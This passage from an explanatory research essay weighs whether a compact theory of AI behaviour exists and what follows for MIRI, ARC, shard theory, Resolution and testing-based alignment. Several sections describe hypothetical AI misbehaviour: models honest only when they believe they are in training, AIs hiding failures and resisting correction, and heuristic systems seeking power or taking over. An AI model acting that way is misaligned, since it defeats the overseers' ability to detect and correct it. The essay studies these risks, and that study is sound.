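Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures of inconsistency, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families. This is strong evidence against the claim that larger models are less consistent overall. Hägele's measure still measures something narrower, the share of the remaining error that is inconsistent.

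The objection is weaker against the results for long reasoning. Models were less accurate on the questions that took more reasoning, so this flaw should have lowered their scores there, not raised them. The comparison of long and short attempts at the same question also held accuracy roughly constant. Long chains of reasoning therefore seem to produce more erratic failures, at least in these models, which are old by late-2026 standards.

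Even a score of 1 would be compatible with a simple theory of behaviour. An agent that always aimed for the right outcome but occasionally slipped at random would get that score. We could still predict its behaviour very well from its goal and how often it slipped.

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 models, including the newer Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, on 175 questions with clear meanings and either high stakes or fairly obvious good answers. One question was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. The models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 is perfect consistency. Graham and colleagues caution that the test detects only glaring contradictions, so a good score doesn't prove a model is coherent.

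Versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on narrow data did much worse. One, which had learned to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked 20 times who it was. Most of these versions were about as good at school mathematics as the original, although the two least coherent were noticeably worse. Capability therefore doesn't guarantee coherence. Mixing ordinary examples into the narrow data restored coherence in both models the team tried this on.

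### What evidence would favour each side?

Most tests fit utilities to one kind of question and check them on more questions of the same kind. A harder test would fit them to short questions, then use them to predict what a model does during long tasks in which it has to give something up to get what it ranks highest. The case for a compact theory of behaviour would be much stronger if one set of utilities predicted behaviour accurately across many such tasks, and more accurately for more capable models. If every new setting needed its own utilities, the description would grow with the number of settings, as sceptics would expect.

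Researchers could test the hot mess hypothesis by running models of different capability repeatedly on the same long tasks, then measuring the total variation in each model's behaviour and the share of its errors due to that variation. The hypothesis would gain support if more capable models varied more in total on tasks of the same difficulty. If they varied less, and their remaining failures kept leading to the same unintended result, a theory that attributes a goal to the model would predict those failures better.

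Researchers would also need to find out where any coherence comes from. Developers train assistants to behave like one consistent character, and Graham's results suggest that a small amount of narrow training can undo that consistency. If systems with very different training all became more coherent as they became more capable, that would favour a theory of intelligent behaviour in general. If this happened only in assistants, a short theory of their behaviour might describe only the character developers trained them to play.

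## What happens to theory-first alignment if no compact theory exists?

The effect on theory-first alignment depends on what the missing theory was supposed to describe. Research on ideal reasoners could remain viable even if trained networks turned out to be too messy for a compact theory. Every theory of ideal reasoning could also fail without ending research on how networks learn. One research programme hardly needs a compact theory of minds.

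### Theories of agents

MIRI's agent foundations research, which became its focus in 2013, needs a short theory of ideal reasoning for agents that are part of the world they reason about. One aim is to learn when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that made it safe. If good reasoning has no general principles, no theorem about this will cover every capable agent. Researchers would have to study each design separately, and today's designs come from training. They would still have some useful concepts and a catalogue of ways in which agents can go wrong.

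MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team (MIRI, 2024), and in 2026 it has been publishing policy memos and news analysis. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said the change came because people at MIRI expect dangerous AI too soon for anyone to finish the theory. That isn't evidence that the theory doesn't exist. Demski planned to continue the research anyway. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee gave a personal view that many of the team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the ideas would help align a real system.

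Kosoy's own programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, needs a short theory of how agents learn as well as how they reason. Kosoy starts from AIXI and the mathematics of learning from rewards, and looks for what they lack. The theory should cover anything that learns about the world and makes long-term plans, including humans and aliens. Kosoy wants to use it to prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that a method of alignment works. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes one candidate method, Physicalist Superimitation, which it calls hypothetical. Kosoy designed it to learn a user's values and act on them.

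This agenda needs a learner simple enough to prove theorems about, and neural networks so far are not that simple. It doesn't need a short description of what a mind contains. Kosoy told Petillo that human values are detailed and specific because they come from complicated accidents of evolution, but a theorem about a learner could still apply to a system that had learned those values from data.

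*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding application by Kosoy, proposes to study how learners benefit when the world's regularities consist of simpler, reusable parts. The result might explain why deep learning works, or it might lead to different algorithms that perform as well as deep learning and come with guarantees. Only the second outcome is possible if neural networks have no compact theory, and very little of the agenda would remain if no efficient learner has one. At the time of the application, the group had only two members and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year.

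### Redirecting an AI's search

Wentworth and Lorell summarise their three-step plan in *The Plan* (2025). Researchers first learn enough about abstraction to make interpretability reliable. They then look through an AI's concepts for one that would make a good goal. Finally, they find the machinery the AI uses to search for ways of achieving things, and point it at that concept.

The first two steps need a short theory of which concepts are natural and how networks represent them. Without it, researchers could not be sure which concept they had found, or that it would keep its meaning in new situations. The last step needs the network to contain a general search procedure that stores its goal separately enough for someone to replace it. If the network is instead ten thousand heuristics that each push towards a different action, it has no separate goal to replace.

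At the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell saw natural latents as their first foothold and were looking for the next. The theory might identify the variables that belong in a law, such as the temperature and volume of a gas, but it reveals little about the law that connects them. Wentworth and Lorell understood even less about how networks represent what they learn.

One critic of the plan asked what it would take to edit a human so that they devoted the rest of their life to proving a particular theorem and then printing the proof on every planet in the galaxy. The critic expects values to be spread throughout a mind and mixed up with its understanding, which would make installing precise new ones about as hard as writing a new mind.

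A defender replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, as when a novelist works out how to rob a bank. People also keep giving their reasoning new targets when they break a hard problem into easier ones. This makes it plausible that a mind has machinery someone could redirect for ten minutes. But the plan needs a change that lasts while the system keeps learning, and a redirected person might well notice the change and try to undo it.

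### One wrong goal or many

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed, describes minds without a single goal to redirect. According to the theory, a person's values are heuristics that particular situations activate. A baby that enjoys juice learns to grab any juice it sees. Later, when it can remember that there is juice behind it, it learns to turn around and grab that too. The baby develops similar heuristics, called shards, for friendly adults and new toys, and its plans emerge as the shards compete to influence what it does.

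Ngo complained that shard theory is not a theory, or even a hypothesis, because it mostly restates the common assumption that networks are a set of heuristics. He thought the interesting question was how simple heuristics combine into larger parts that pursue goals more and more consistently, an idea he traced to Minsky. Turner answered that the common assumption brings to mind a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas shards interlock and build on one another. But he agreed that the account of how shards come to form a planner had a substantial gap.

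Turner later found evidence that a network trained to solve mazes had several situation-dependent goals. This supports the description of networks as heuristics, but Ngo's criticism still mostly holds. A theory of shards should predict from a system's training which shards will form and which will prevail when they conflict, and nobody can make those predictions yet.

If sceptics are right that AI systems are tangles of heuristics, that is somewhat reassuring, because seizing power takes many steps towards the same end, and a system with no consistent goal may never put them together. But developers deliberately train AI systems to carry out long plans, and even unrelated heuristics can favour the same step. More computing power and freedom from interruption would help with nearly any task, so a system with many small, separate goals might still seek both.

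A tangle of heuristics would also be harder to repair than a single wrong goal, because developers would have many things to find and change instead of one. If a system deceives people because of many separate heuristics, developers may remove only those that show up in tests. The experiments on arithmetic illustrate the difficulty, because models kept much of their accuracy when researchers switched off one type of heuristic.

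These two pictures lead to different safety research. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that people who think of intelligence as one universal capacity tend to worry about superintelligence and look for a unified solution to alignment. Pluralists expect different dangers in different areas, each with its own remedy. But if separate heuristics can combine into one dangerous plan, remedies designed area by area could miss it.

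### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a programme that could work even if no compact theory exists. ARC seeks explanations of networks, written in a formal language, that an algorithm would use instead of a person. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) accepts that an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. The algorithm should still be able to use it to predict behaviour that is too rare to find by running the network many times.

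Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, and each is true of one output in a million. If the conditions are unrelated, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Researchers would need about 10¹⁸ outputs to find this by running the network, which would take more than 30,000 years at a million outputs per second. If they know that the conditions are unrelated, they can measure each one separately with about three million outputs in total.

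An explanation in ARC's sense doesn't have to give a reason for everything. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input and answers yes 49 per cent of the time, although a rough analysis predicted 50 per cent. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations happen to produce a yes. In that case there is no further reason for the missing percentage point. The explanation only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, so that the algorithm can check the 1,024 combinations itself.

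ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. ARC expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure.

Networks with no short description would therefore be only a small problem for ARC. But ARC does need a general method for finding explanations, because people would never finish explaining a large model if they had to invent a new kind of explanation for every circuit. ARC hopes that an automatic search can build the explanation while gradient descent trains the network, using about as much compute as the training does.

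Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes theory-first alignment as two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained the surprising patterns they found. The second is that explaining a network isn't much harder than training it, and Christiano puts the odds of that below 50 per cent. The greater doubt about the second bet is reasonable, because the patterns mathematicians have explained were mostly simple enough to discover by hand.

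ARC has made progress on the easiest case, wide networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents ARC's method for estimating the average output of these networks without running them, which is more accurate than sampling. Trained networks are harder, and they are the case that matters for safety. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

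### Theories of training

Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will help with AI safety, but that depends on there being a short theory of the learning process. If there isn't one, interpretability researchers will lack firm grounds for some of their assumptions about features, and developers will still have to choose training data largely by trial and error. The contents of networks could be as messy as Minsky expected, but that wouldn't affect these hopes much, because Simon and colleagues already leave the study of those contents to others.

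Partial success would also be useful. Simon and colleagues point to "local theories" that cover one piece of the training process and are already in use. One helps engineers trace a network's behaviour to particular training examples. Such a method might help developers find out which examples led a model to hide its mistakes, even if nobody ever explains training as a whole. But the case that learning mechanics will make AI safer still rests on what it might do later.

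### Would engineering be enough?

If no compact theory exists, developers may have no better option than to build systems, test them and fix what goes wrong. This could still be inadequate, because test results may not carry over to conditions nobody has tested.

Suppose a system completes a million test tasks without a serious failure. If the tests are a random sample of the work it will do, developers can be 95 per cent confident that it seriously fails on fewer than about three tasks in a million. They can't infer from this how often it will fail on different kinds of tasks, or when it is no longer under observation. A model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, an example Christiano gives, would have excellent test results.

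A network made of heuristics is harder to test than one with a general method. If a network adds by a procedure that works for numbers of any length, someone who has identified the procedure can expect it to work on longer numbers than those tested. If it uses a different rule for each range of numbers, each new range needs its own test. So if the sceptics are right that networks are made of heuristics, the case for relying on tests is weaker.

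Geoffrey Irving, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours about a case where training failed to generalise. In about 2022, DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, and then taught it to write poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it would also write horribly racist poems. Newer models generalise better, but Irving thinks developers rely on this too much. No existing model is superintelligent, so tests of existing models can't directly show how a superintelligent system will behave.

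Wentworth and Lorell argue that engineering usually works well only where people already understand the foundations. The historical evidence is mixed, since engineers built useful steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics. But when a boiler exploded, people could see that it had failed and build a better one. An AI that has learned to avoid penalties has a reason to hide its failures and resist correction. If it is capable enough to succeed, developers lose the feedback that trial and error depends on.

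### Would alignment be hopeless?

The lack of a compact theory would not prove that making superhuman AI safe is impossible, because assurance does not always require a complete theory. In ARC's example, a single fact about the network, that three conditions are unrelated, is enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The compact proofs for small transformers also gave useful guarantees without explaining the noise in the weights.

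A serious objection is that a partial guarantee may be worth little against a superintelligent adversary, which would look for the gap as a burglar looks for the one unlocked door. Researchers therefore need good evidence about whether a system is looking for gaps, and about the few routes by which it could do great harm, but they would not need to explain unrelated abilities such as translating poetry.

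### The remaining options

Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others founded in 2026, works mainly on **partial theories**. It wants reasons to expect good behaviour in situations that developers can't control, without aiming for a complete understanding of deep learning. One of its goals is to prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough training and data. It does not expect to prove this for neural networks, so it will make simplifying assumptions about training and then try to bring real training closer to them. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* suggests that funders have taken the idea seriously.

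The assumptions may not hold. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and the method works only if the honest side can expose the other's errors. Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI by having people debate physics problems. Dishonest debaters could win with long, complicated arguments that contained a flaw neither side could locate. Irving says this problem is easy to describe mathematically but has no good solution yet.

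This counts both for and against partial theories. Researchers now know exactly which assumption fails, and Simon and colleagues want a good theory to state this kind of limit. But researchers learned it from an experiment, not from the theory.

**Theories of ideal agents** could serve as a guide even if no real system closely resembles one. This is roughly Demski's position, though Ngo worried that the ideal might be incoherent. A simplified model can also refute a general claim. Kosoy came to take the danger of AI seriously after seeing that it is mathematically possible for an agent of any capability to pursue any goal, so nothing guarantees that a very intelligent AI will care about people. That argument needs only a coherent example, but it can't show how likely such an AI is. To estimate that, researchers need to know something about training.

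Alignment theory doesn't have to model AIs as perfect reasoners. Irving suggests modelling a future AI as a collection of superhuman heuristics and asking whether a given oversight method would still work. This kind of theory accepts the sceptics' view of intelligence from the start. Irving says nobody can yet prove that any current method would work, even in such simple settings.

**Understandable systems** would avoid the problem of explaining networks after training. Kosoy hopes that learning theory will produce algorithms that can compete with deep learning. Some learners already have a nearly complete theory, such as support vector machines, which classify examples by drawing a boundary between classes. But engineers mostly prefer neural networks for hard tasks because they work better.

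A safe but weak system would not solve the whole problem, because other developers could still build dangerous ones. Kosoy told Petillo that a program that does nothing is also perfectly safe. Kosoy wants systems powerful enough to defend people against unsafe AI, which requires superhuman planning. Hänni's objection applies here too, because such a system might reorganise its own thinking until its designers no longer understood it.

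The leading AI companies rely on **trial and error**, combining training for good character, AI systems that help supervise other AI systems, and monitoring. Irving recalls that Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was already arguing in about 2018 that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving thinks the companies' approach could work, but sees no strong argument that it will.

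Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. A breakdown here means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Different methods may well fail together, for example if all very capable models learn to behave well only because training rewards it. Christiano also thinks developers could push the existing methods much harder than they have. One commenter doubted that this would be enough, arguing that most of what people call alignment methods is ordinary training with more carefully designed rewards.

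**Delay** would give the other approaches more time. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving when the right time to slow down would be, he answered "Now". He thinks that any one company would find it hard to slow down alone, but that an agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough. Christiano thinks that even a four-year delay is less likely than not, and that AI would cause a great deal of confusion in the meantime.

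Kosoy thinks that policy can only buy time and that developing theory is the most important use of that time. If no compact theory exists, that use is much less promising, and waiting for a full understanding of intelligence would be a mistake. People would need a different standard for when to continue AI development, such as reliable monitoring or a partial theory that had passed many difficult tests.

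### Could AI find a theory too long for people?

A theory could be too long for people to find or follow and still be far shorter than the networks it describes. AI systems might be able to find such a theory. In June 2026, Resolution cited AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI systems have since proved several more famous theorems. People can trust even very long proofs if they are formal, because a simple program can check them line by line.

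But the program can only confirm that the proof establishes the statement someone wrote down. Mathematicians settled the wording of the famous conjectures long ago, but there is no agreed mathematical statement of what it means for a network not to deceive its users. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they don't think AI systems are yet as good at such judgements as the best human researchers.

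In a 2021 discussion, Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, disagreed about how far AI's mathematical ability would help with alignment. Yudkowsky thought that a "shallow mind" might prove a major theorem by combining a huge memory for patterns with a very long search, but he denied that this had much in common with solving alignment. Ngo was more hopeful that AI could help with alignment before it became dangerous. The proofs of 2026 confirm that AI can prove major theorems, but they do little to settle the disagreement, because a proof checker can verify a proof and nobody has anything comparable for a proposed solution to alignment.

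*The Plan* raises the same difficulty. Wentworth and Lorell expect to hand some of their work to AI if time is short, but they think human understanding will remain the bottleneck, because somebody has to distinguish actual progress from "slop", output that looks plausible and achieves nothing. In Barnes's debates, the honest debaters often suspected that an argument was wrong but couldn't say where, which suggests this worry is justified.

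Resolution responds by using theory and experiment to check each other. An idea from an AI has to make mathematical sense, and its predictions have to come true. This should remove many bad ideas, though Resolution isn't confident that automated research will work in time, even if the AI systems are honest. Ngo has also raised the concern that an AI able to do alignment research could do almost the same work to make AI more capable.

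ARC's approach would let people use a theory without reading it. An algorithm would make predictions from an explanation, and people could judge the explanation by whether those predictions come true. That works for common events but not for the rare ones that ARC most wants to predict. If the algorithm estimates the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁸ per output when it is really 10⁻¹², researchers would need about a trillion outputs to have a good chance of seeing one. Confidence in such a low estimate would have to come from understanding why the algorithm works, so the explanation could be as long as the network, but the algorithm would have to be simple enough for people to understand.

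Simon and colleagues want a theory that people can read, because the alternative is to trust AI systems to police themselves. A long theory could still help if people understood the method for checking it. If they had to rely on a second AI to check the first one's theory, they would need some other reason to trust the second AI.
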